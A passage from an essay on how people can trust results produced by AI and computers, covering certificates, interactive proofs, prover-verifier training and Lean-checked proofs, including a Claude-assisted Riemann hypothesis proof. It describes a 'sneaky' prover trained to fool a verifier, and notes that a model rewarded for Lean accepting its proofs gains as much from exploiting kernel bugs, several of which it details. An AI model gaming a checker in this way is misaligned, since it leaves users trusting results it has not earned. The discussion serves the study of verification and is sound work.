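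All this weakens the protection a derivation gives human readers, because few of them check everything. Easwaran notes that mathematicians usually check certain steps and skip the rest, which works well if they can tell where a mistake is likely to be. If they can no longer tell from the writing, their choice of steps may be little better than random. In a proof of 1,000 steps with one bad step, a reader who checks 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of checking the bad one, and would have to check 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

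## Certificates that are cheaper to check than to find

A reader who can check everything does not have to guess where a mistake is likely to be. For some results, the system can supply a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm the result with much less work than it took to find. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is not prime. The ten-line program needs 82 divisions to find 83, but Bernard can check the factors with one multiplication. On a 100-digit number the same search could take about 10⁵⁰ divisions, but a computer can multiply two 50-digit factors almost instantly.

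### A certificate that 97 is prime

It is less obvious what could certify that a number is prime, since the claim is that no factor exists. Vaughan Pratt described a short certificate for this in 1975. For 97 it consists of the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The checker raises 5 to certain powers and keeps only the remainders on division by 97. Repeated squaring makes this quick:

- 5² leaves 25, 5⁴ leaves 43, 5⁸ leaves 6, 5¹⁶ leaves 36 and 5³² leaves 35.
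- 5⁴⁸ is 5³² × 5¹⁶, and 35 × 36 = 1260, which leaves 96.
- 5⁹⁶ is the square of 5⁴⁸, and 96² = 9216, which leaves 1.

So 5⁹⁶ leaves 1, while 5⁴⁸ and 5³² do not. These facts are enough to prove that 97 is prime:

1. Let *d* be the smallest exponent for which the power of 5 leaves 1. The remainders repeat every *d* steps, so only exponents divisible by *d* give 1. Since 5⁹⁶ leaves 1, *d* divides 96.
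2. The only primes that divide 96 are 2 and 3. If *d* were smaller than 96, it would therefore divide 96/2 = 48 or 96/3 = 32, and 5⁴⁸ or 5³² would leave 1. Neither does, so *d* is 96.
3. The powers from 5¹ to 5⁹⁶ therefore leave 96 different remainders. None of these is 0, because every later power would then leave 0 too. So they are the numbers from 1 to 96 in some order.
4. Suppose 97 had a factor *q* between 1 and 97. Some power of 5 in the list leaves the remainder *q*, so *q* divides that power, and therefore also 5⁹⁶. But 5⁹⁶ is one more than a multiple of 97, and so one more than a multiple of *q*. This is impossible, so 97 is prime.

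For a small number like 97, dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is quicker than checking a certificate. For a 100-digit prime *n*, computing each power takes fewer than 700 multiplications. The certificate must also show that the listed factors of *n* − 1 are prime, so each large factor needs its own certificate. The numbers shrink fast enough that the full certificate stays short.

Finding the factors of *n* − 1 takes the most computation. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid this when any large prime will do, which is to choose the factors first, multiply them together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. A reader can check the finished certificate without knowing how anyone found it. A list of Miller–Rabin bases is not transferable in this way, because the reader has to trust that the bases were chosen at random.

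### Programs that return a witness

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate, or witness, with every answer. In the scheme described in *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), the program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* and a witness *w*. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

Their first example concerns graphs. A graph is bipartite if someone can colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program would just answer yes or no. The certifying version works as follows:

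1. Colour any point red and put it on a list.
2. Take a point off the list. Give each of its uncoloured neighbours the opposite colour, record which point the neighbour got its colour from, and add the neighbour to the list. Repeat until the list is empty. If some points are still uncoloured, start again with one of them.
3. Look at every line. If each joins a red point to a green one, return "bipartite" and the colouring.
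4. Otherwise, some line joins two points of the same colour. Follow the recorded points back from both ends until the two trails meet. Return "not bipartite" and the loop formed by the two trails and the line.

The loop always has an odd number of lines. Colours alternate along each trail, so if the two ends have the same colour, the trails are both even or both odd in length. Together they have an even number of lines, and the line between the two ends makes the total odd.

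Suppose five points, numbered 1 to 5, form a ring. The program colours 1 red, 2 and 5 green, and then 3 and 4 red. The line between 3 and 4 joins two red points, and the trails 3–2–1 and 4–5–1 complete a loop of five lines. To check the answer, a user confirms that these lines are in the graph and counts them. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of lines. The user does not need to know that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop, or how the program found this one.

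McConnell and colleagues say that a checker must be simple and that the user must be able to understand why the witness proves the answer. *GraphTrials* (2024) lists similar conditions and points out that "trivial" to check and "simple" to prove are vague, since what counts as simple depends on the user.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier proposed a different kind of checker, which works with ordinary programs that return no witness and often tests an answer by running the program on other inputs. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher turned to witnesses after finding a bug in their software library, LEDA. Its program for deciding whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines had been in intensive use for two years before anyone noticed the bug. Around 1995 they began to rewrite the library's algorithms to return witnesses. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that for several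 years afterwards nobody found an error in any of LEDA's graph algorithms, and that the witness checkers would most likely have exposed one.

The user still has to trust the checker. Because the checker is small, people can prove it correct even when proving the main program correct is infeasible. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) shows this for several graph problems.

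A neural network could also supply the colouring or the loop, and the same checker would work. But McConnell and colleagues' general method for making programs certifying is harder to apply to neural networks. They prove that any deterministic program can return some kind of witness with little extra computation, but their construction starts from a formal proof that the program is correct, and nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

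### Proof by questioning

A written certificate has to answer every doubt in advance. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the checker can ask questions instead. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has limited time but can choose questions at random. The protocol must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. In the version Amit and colleagues use, this happens with probability 1.
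- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability greater than some small number *s*, whatever strategy it uses.

Suppose a system claims that two graphs, G and H, are really different, meaning that nobody can turn one into the other by renaming its points. If each has 20 points, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match them up, so Bernard cannot try them all. He can do this instead:

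1. He secretly flips a coin to choose G or H.
2. He renames the points of the chosen graph at random and shows the system the result.
3. The system has to identify which graph he started from.
4. He rejects the claim if the system is wrong. Otherwise he repeats the test with a new coin flip.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough system can always work out which one Bernard chose. If they are the same apart from the names of their points, a renamed copy of G looks exactly like a renamed copy of H, and the system can only guess. Its chance of passing is then 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and less than one in a million after 20.

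According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the same protocol can check an ordinary program's answer that two graphs are different. If the program's answer is that they match, the program can supply the matching.

Interaction greatly extends what a weak verifier can check. A result Adi Shamir published in 1992 implies that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes an astronomical amount of time. This does not make the prover's work easy, but such proofs have some practical use. *iSMC* (2026) presents a program that checks the behaviour of other systems and certifies its answers with interactive proofs.

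### Strong evidence without a derivation

Bernard has excellent evidence that G and H are different, but he doesn't know how they differ. Each correct answer only identifies the graph he chose, which he already knew. He could have produced a record that looked just like the real one by flipping the coins, renaming the points and writing down the right answers himself.

Cryptographers use this idea to define a zero-knowledge proof. As *VRMaaS* (2026) sets out, the definition requires a program, called a simulator, that produces conversations no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Bernard's protocol meets this definition only if he follows the rules. If he showed the system a third graph, he might learn whether it matched G or H, so stronger versions first make the verifier show that the graph came from one of the two.

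Zero-knowledge proofs do not fit neatly into the division between testimony and derivation. Bernard does not take the system's word for the claim, since a system with a long record of lying would convince him just as well. But he also has not derived, from the definitions of G and H, that they differ. He has derived that a false statement would survive 20 rounds less than once in a million times, and he has observed that this statement survived. His evidence is like an experimental result, because it depends on his having run the procedure properly. If the system could see his coin flips, its answers would not be evidence that G and H differ.

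Bernard cannot pass this evidence on to Anna by showing her the record, because he could have made it up. If she believes him when he says he kept the coin secret, she is relying on his testimony. Bernard is therefore the only person for whom the protocol has removed the need to trust the prover.

Some protocols avoid this restriction. If the verifier's questions are random numbers that do not need to be secret, the prover can calculate them from its own earlier messages using a scrambling function whose output is hard to control. The prover then publishes the whole conversation, and anyone can check it. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes this method, known as Fiat–Shamir, and notes that its security depends on assumptions about which computations are hard. Anna no longer has to trust Bernard, but a prover with enough computing power might cheat.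 Even if these assumptions hold, she may still have no derivation that explains why the claim is true.

### Training systems to show their work

In 2024, researchers tried two ways of training learned systems to support their results in a form that someone else could check. One also trained the checker, while the other used a human-written checker.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school-level mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but people with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling good solutions from bad ones. Late in training, many solutions were almost unintelligible even though the answers were right.

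Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round they first trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct. They then trained the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated the same way. They trained the next verifier on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool.

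Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people became better at judging them. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, but less accurate than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues, who trained both models, called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 60 per cent for the helpful solutions and about 80 per cent for the model trained for correctness alone.

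Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model might find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee tried this, training a "solver" for accuracy and then a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 school-level problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. Their version of the older method, using the same small models, reached 22.3 per cent. They note that this version might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its proof.

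The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee did not test whether humans could check the translated solutions more easily, so it is less clear that people benefited. A translator can also preserve a wrong answer that the solver gave. The training discourages it from making such an answer look convincing, but another learned model judges what is convincing. That model's approval is only as reliable as its record, and a prover might find mistakes that it misses. The same is true of Kirchner and colleagues' verifier.

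Amit and colleagues avoided this weakness by using a fixed verifier whose soundness people can prove. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then gets the verifier to accept it. In their experiment, a small network had to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The certificate was a pair of integers, one to multiply each input, chosen so that the two products add up to the answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the pair can be −1 and 3, since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both inputs. The equation shows that any number dividing both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

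| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none requested |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to supply proofs lowered the network's accuracy by about one percentage point. Correct answers without a valid proof were a larger problem. With the training in the second row, there would be about 385 of these in every 1,000 answers, and a user could not tell them from the 12 wrong answers. With the best method, only about 40 answers in 1,000 would lack a valid proof, and about 14 of those would be wrong, so a missing proof would be a good reason for doubt.

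Training with automatic checks has since become common. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of their method. But the check is often just a comparison with a known answer. Such training may make the model more accurate, but it doesn't give the user a certificate for the model's answer to a new question.

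### When a person has to check

People make mistakes that the theory of interactive proofs does not allow for. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adds these mistakes to the model. A language model defends a claim, and a person makes a series of small checks and accepts the claim only after enough of them succeed. More checks give more protection against a false claim, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim. If a person makes each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a true claim passes all 20 of 20 checks about 67 per cent of the time.

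Random checks are also much weaker when an error affects only a small part of the answer, such as one bad step in a long proof. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule against a list of requirements. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, checking one at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the problem, so it would be easier to go through the whole list. The graph protocol is far more efficient because a prover making a false claim has only an even chance of passing each round.

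Zhang and colleagues prove that their method limits errors, given reliable figures for how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. They have not measured these figures for people. In simulations where a second language model did the checking, answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

Checking is harder when correctness depends on human judgement, as it does for a long legal contract. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a verifier can sometimes need only a few human judgements. Their main condition is that the final verdict would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements changed, so that a random sample is enough. This condition fails if one bad clause can ruin the contract. They cite a proof that no interactive method can cover every computation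 of this kind, because the verifier has to check every judgement when the result depends on all of them.

### Results with no short certificate

For many yes-or-no questions, only one of the two answers has a known short certificate. If a system claims that a lorry can visit 60 towns in under 1,000 kilometres, it can show the route. If it claims that no such route exists, it may have no short certificate to show. Nobody has found a kind of certificate that is short for every claim that a route doesn't exist, and most complexity theorists expect that there is none. The system could in principle give an interactive proof, but it might need an impractical amount of computation to do so. A formal proof can certify a mathematical theorem, though it may be extremely long.

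A certificate that a prediction was computed correctly does not show that the prediction is true. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. A hospital could use one to confirm that a particular network produced the output "tumour" from a particular scan, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. VRMaaS applies such methods to reward models, which are networks that score other models' answers during training. The proofs can tie a score to a particular set of weights, but they cannot show that the answer deserved that score.

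Without a certificate, a user often knows only how accurate a system is on average. The network that found greatest common divisors without proofs was right on 99.8 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, but it could reach that figure while failing on every pair of some rare kind. A user with such pairs would get wrong answers without warning. The verifier's guarantee holds for each pair separately. A self-proving network's ability to produce proofs is still measured only on average, so it might never prove its answers for that user's pairs, but the user would then know that the answers still needed checking.

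## Computer-checked proofs that no person has read

A formal proof can certify a theorem even if it is far too long for anyone to read, because a computer can check it. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, in this way in November 2026.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function's value is the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays about as close as it can to a known estimate.

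On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*, Alpöge listed 20 steps dated between 6 October and 16 November. He had chosen the direction of the work and the analogies to explore, but near the end Claude got far ahead of him. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

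Alpöge released Lean code instead of a proof written for people to read. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to finish.

A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which relies on four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out on his blog on 12 November. The criteria, given as questions in Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

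Mathematicians had never settled a problem of this size so quickly. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain. From 2003 to 2014, Hales led a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check. Alpöge's proof was already written in Lean, so the volunteers only had to run the checks.

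The volunteers first compiled the code into proofs in Lean's core language, which Lean can save in an export file. Dozens of people obtained the same export, 61,570,595,788 bytes long. Lean source code can also contain programs that run during compilation, and a dishonest author could use one to tamper with the kernel. An export contains only definitions and proofs, with nothing to run, so the volunteers gave it to several proof checkers.

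### What acceptance leaves to trust

Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks still relies on at least six things:

1. Lean's axioms and rules do not lead to false theorems.
2. The kernel applies those rules correctly.
3. The compiler and the supporting software turned the kernel's source code into a program that behaves as the source code specifies.
4. The hardware ran the program without a fault that mattered.
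5. The people who reported the check did run it on this proof, and reported the outcome truthfully.
6. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

Lean's three standard axioms are close to principles that most mathematicians already use. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another lets a proof group objects together and treat each group as a single object, and the third lets it choose an element from any nonempty collection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the library's five main theorems depend only on these axioms. This rules out the simple cheat of adding the hypothesis itself as an axiom. But running more checkers cannot provide evidence for the axioms, because all the checkers assume them.

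Rechecking is much more useful for catching errors in the kernel, the compiler and the hardware. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, while nanoda, a checker by other programmers, is written in Rust. A mistake in one program, or in the compiler that translated it, is unlikely to occur in the same form in the other, and a random fault in one computer's memory will not recur on dozens of others. Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, found that nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes. A third checker, con-leche, took about three and a quarter minutes.

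Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If dozens of people obtain the same export, they all have the same proof, but it may still be invalid. Sutherland also ran the lean4lean checker, which accepted all 175,187 files, although five needed another run after hitting a step limit. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

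The checkers con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Unlike a track record, this guarantee covers proofs that nobody has tried yet. But another program had to check the guarantee, and it does not cover hardware faults or a compiler that mistranslates the checker.

Most people did not run any of these programs, so they rely on reports from those who did. Many people who do not work for Anthropic have made such reports. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and do the same, which makes a false report easy to expose.

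Reports can still be imprecise. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the export. But according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's public log showed on 22 November that he was still rechecking the full export with that kernel. The statement may well be accurate, since the kernel had already accepted every file separately and someone else may have finished the full run sooner. Readers could notice the difference only because Sutherland published a log of each check.

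The remaining item is the formal statement, which Alpöge did not write. Loeffler and Stoll had added it to Mathlib before there was any proof (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly that statement.

### Bugs in the kernel

A small kernel is easier to get right than a large one. Mario Carneiro, the main author of lean4lean, recalls that Lean's designers wanted simple foundations partly because they periodically heard about bugs in the more complicated kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq). But in the summer of 2026, people using AI found several serious bugs in Lean's kernel too.

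The most serious bugs are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept an invalid proof. People who find one usually demonstrate it by getting the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof. Since every statement follows from False, such a kernel can also accept proofs of both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. Checking an export with the recommended tool, comparator, avoided the problem.

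A more serious bug came to light days later. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof exploited the kernel's failure to check part of certain complicated definitions and did not identify a real exception to the conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

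Comparator gave no protection this time. The Rust checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean's notes on the fix (2026) recommend updating both programs. Independent programming protects well against accidents, because two teams rarely make the same mistake, but less well against an author who knows a mistake in each program and writes a proof that exploits both.

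In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to get a proof of False accepted, which Lean's September release notes (2026) describe:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never wrongly answers "yes", but it sometimes answers "no" when the expressions are in fact equal. To save time, the kernel remembered successful comparisons and chained them together, so if A matched B and B matched C, it treated A and C as equal even if its own test would have failed to match them. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier questions, and a specially built proof could use this to derive False. The checker nanoda rejected both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent produced.
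- Another check gave a definite "no" in some cases where the kernel should have rejected the expression altogether. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof, though lean4lean probably would not have.
- The third bug was in the software that manages memory while Lean runs. This software counts how many times a program is using each object. A proof could make the count so large that it started again from zero, which corrupted the memory and eventually let a false proof through. Checkers that did not use this software were safe.

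The same release stopped Lean from building with old versions of an arithmetic library, because bugs in those versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. So some of the faults were outside the few thousand lines of code people mean when they call the kernel small.

Each of Selsam's exploits needed a deliberately constructed input, so ordinary users who write their own proofs are unlikely to trigger one by accident. But a model trained with a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof gets the same reward for an exploit as for a real proof. A long proof from such a model therefore deserves the same precautions as a proof from a stranger.

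A second checker adds more assurance if it errs independently of the first. Suppose a proof of a famous conjecture has one chance in 1,000 of being valid before any check, and a checker accepts every valid proof and one invalid proof in 10,000. After the checker accepts the proof, the probability that it is valid is about 91 per cent. If a second checker with the same error rate also accepts it, and the two err independently, the probability rises to about 99.999 per cent. If the second checker instead accepts half of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, the probability rises only to about 95 per cent.

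Public test collections such as Lean Kernel Arena are useful for evaluating proof checkers. Lean Kernel Arena gives each checker valid and invalid proofs, and ranks highest those that accept the fewest invalid ones. Disagreements between checkers can also reveal bugs that neither checker's developers would have found alone.

For the Riemann hypothesis, very little doubt remains about the kernel. Lean's developers had fixed the known bugs two months earlier, and the checkers that accepted the proof included two with formal guarantees. A model that had found a way to prove False would also not have needed 17 million lines, since it could then have proved any theorem in a few. An exploit could still be buried in a long proof, but the different checkers make that very unlikely. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something odd was about zero.

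### Did the computer make mathematics empirical?

After Appel and Haken's 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem, philosophers began to argue about proofs that no person had read. They asked whether anyone could know the theorem a priori, meaning without relying on observation or experiment, as people know that 7 + 5 is 12.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem was known only empirically. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this for the month of computation in Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko thought that accepting the theorem therefore required an extra premise, which Duede and Davey state as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." No one can establish that premise by reasoning alone. It is a claim about equipment, like the claim that a thermometer is accurate,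 so whatever depends on it is empirical.

Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon. The other Martians can follow Simon's early proofs, but his later ones are too long for them, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a reason in mathematics. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer has the same logical form, although people have much better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon. In the terms used for Anna and Bernard, he held that a computer proof introduces something like testimony into the middle of a derivation.

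Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed in 1980 that the four-color theorem was known empirically, but denied that this was new. They argued that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and on the belief that whoever did them had been careful.

Tyler Burge disagreed with all three in 1998. He began with the role of memory in proofs. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she has already proved a lemma and carry on. She does not first test how reliable her memory is, and her paper will not include the premise "my memory is usually accurate". According to Burge, her conclusion rests on the reasoning she remembers, not on the fact that she remembers it, and she may rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it.

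Burge called memory a resource for reason, and said the same of eyesight when someone uses it to read a proof. A thermometer is different because it supplies information that reasoning cannot. He argued that Appel and Haken's computer belonged with memory because it carried out the mathematicians' own reasoning faster than they could. They were entitled to believe its output unless they saw signs that it was malfunctioning.

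After Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in Coq in 2005, mathematicians could rely on a general proof checker instead of a program written for this one problem. The checker has a much longer track record because people use it for many other proofs. Tymoczko could still point out that this record is empirical, and Burge could reply that the theorem's support does not come from the record.

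### Duede and Davey's argument

Burge was writing about programs whose procedures people had designed. Duede and Davey ask what follows when an opaque learned system finds the proof. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may rely on a resource that carries out their own kind of reasoning, unless they have a reason to doubt it. What they learn in this way they can know a priori.
2. A computer is such a resource only if it is mathematically transparent to them, so that they know its procedure and could in principle say what it is doing at any moment.
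3. A trained neural network is not mathematically transparent.
4. So nobody gains a priori knowledge of a theorem directly from a network's output, however good its record.
5. A proof checker can be mathematically transparent. At any point, its user could in principle say something like "it is now checking that inference 15,435 follows by modus ponens".
6. So when the checker accepts a stored proof of P, its user can know a priori that there is a correct proof of P.
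7. If there is a correct proof of P, then P is true.
8. So the user can know P a priori, even if a network found the proof and no person could ever read it.

An obvious objection to the comparison with memory is that people can reason without a computer but not without memory. Asking for evidence that memory is reliable before using it would make reasoning impossible, but engineers have to test a computer before anyone relies on it. Duede and Davey accept that the tests are necessary. They say the tests establish that the machine can do the reasoning, while the reasoning itself supports the theorem.

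The Lean bugs of 2026 make it harder to maintain that belief in an unread proof can be a priori. On Burge's account, people may trust a resource only while they have no reason to doubt it, and anyone who follows Lean's development now has a reason. To answer the doubt, they have to learn by observation that developers fixed the bugs and that other checkers accepted the proof. Burge could reply that this evidence only removes an obstacle. If a mathematician hears that she had a fever on the day she proved a lemma, and then finds that the thermometer was broken, her reason for believing the lemma is still her proof, not the broken thermometer. That reply may justify keeping the label "a priori", but how confident anyone should be in an unread proof still depends on what they know about the software.

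Transparency, like opacity, is relative to a person. A number theorist who has never seen the kernel's source code is in much the same position with the kernel as with Claude, except that she knows experts have studied the kernel. Duede and Davey's account seems to require her either to learn how the checker works or to rely on the experts' word. Transparency also does not ensure correctness. The faulty shortcut for comparing expressions was in public code, and a person checking a proof by hand would not take that sort of shortcut. Duede and Davey imagine a checker that proceeds exactly as a person would, but a real checker built for speed only approximates this.

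Someone might also object that human colleagues are opaque. Nobody knows what procedure a mathematician's brain follows, yet Burge thinks people can gain a priori knowledge from one another's word. He answers with a case like Simon's, in which nobody can follow a genius's explanations. People may believe the genius because of a good record, but they are then generalising from past cases, so their grounds are inductive. The trouble therefore comes from opaque reasoning, not an opaque brain. This seems the right distinction, and it treats machines fairly. Duede and Davey agree that a reader who checks a short proof printed by a language model knows the theorem a priori, just as if a colleague had written the proof.

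Duede and Davey's view that inductive grounds never amount to mathematical knowledge is more doubtful. Fallis's arguments about probabilistic tests apply here too. If a network had classified a billion graphs without a mistake, its next answer might be less likely to be wrong than a long published proof. They can insist that this would be some other kind of knowledge, but they give little reason to think it would be worse.

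The inference that a correct proof exists also depends on who ran the checker. Duede and Davey write as if the mathematicians who want to know the theorem run the checker themselves, but nearly everyone who accepted the Riemann hypothesis in November relied on other people to run it. On Burge's view, even these people may have an a priori entitlement, since he thinks testimony can pass one on. If so, calling their knowledge a priori doesn't settle whether it rests on testimony or on a derivation.

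### From "there is a proof" to "it is true"

The step from "there is a correct proof of P" to "P" looks too obvious to question. Logicians call it a reflection principle. For a given system of axioms and rules, T, and a given statement, P, the principle is:

if T proves P, then P is true.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

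Let P be "0 = 1". The principle then becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T can prove that 0 is not 1. If it could also prove this instance of the principle, it could prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T, and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T cannot do this.

Martin Löb extended the result in 1955. He showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P. One way to derive this uses Gödel's theorem:

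1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Let U be T with one more axiom, "P is false". Then U can conclude that T does not prove P.
3. If adding "P is false" to T led to a contradiction, T would prove P. So "T does not prove P" amounts to "U is consistent", and U can show this. U therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, U must then be inconsistent. So adding "P is false" to T does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

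A consistent system such as Lean's logic therefore cannot prove that every statement it proves is true. This is why the guarantee that comes with con-leche has to rest on an assumption about set theory. If Lean's logic could prove, without further assumptions, that a checker for the whole of that logic never accepts a falsehood, it would prove its own consistency.

This limit matters less in practice than it may appear to. It gives no reason to doubt that Lean's logic is consistent or that a particular proof is correct. A system's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. People can still prove that a kernel correctly follows the rules of Lean's logic, because that claim is about a program, not about whether the rules lead only to truths.

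Whether a proof is read on paper or checked by computer, anyone who relies on it has to accept its axioms, and cannot prove that they are consistent without assuming something further. A reader who follows every step can accept the conclusion because she accepts the premises and sees that each line follows. Someone who knows only that a checker accepted the proof has not followed the steps, so he also needs a reflection principle, the general claim that what such proofs establish is true.

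For the Riemann hypothesis he needs very little of that claim. Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement in 2002 that uses only elementary ideas. For a positive whole number *n*, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every *n*, the numbers that divide *n* add up to no more than

H + eᴴ × ln H.

For 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the formula gives a limit of about 28.32. If the hypothesis were false, the divisors of some number would add up to more than its limit, and Lean's logic could prove the hypothesis false by a finite calculation. If there were also a valid Lean proof that the hypothesis is true, Lean's logic would be inconsistent. So someone who knows that such a proof exists can accept the hypothesis by assuming only that Lean's logic is consistent, not that every theorem it proves is true.

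One reason to believe the axioms are consistent is that mathematicians have used similar ones for about a century, and logicians have looked hard for contradictions in them without finding any. Both groups also have a picture of what the axioms are meant to describe, which makes the axioms seem true as well as consistent.

### Testimony, derivation or a mixture

Suppose Anna believes the Riemann hypothesis because she read the joint statement, and Bernard believes it because he downloaded the export and ran con-leche on it. If they learned that Claude usually writes invalid proofs, neither would have much reason to change their mind. So neither believes the theorem on Claude's word, even though Claude found most of the proof.

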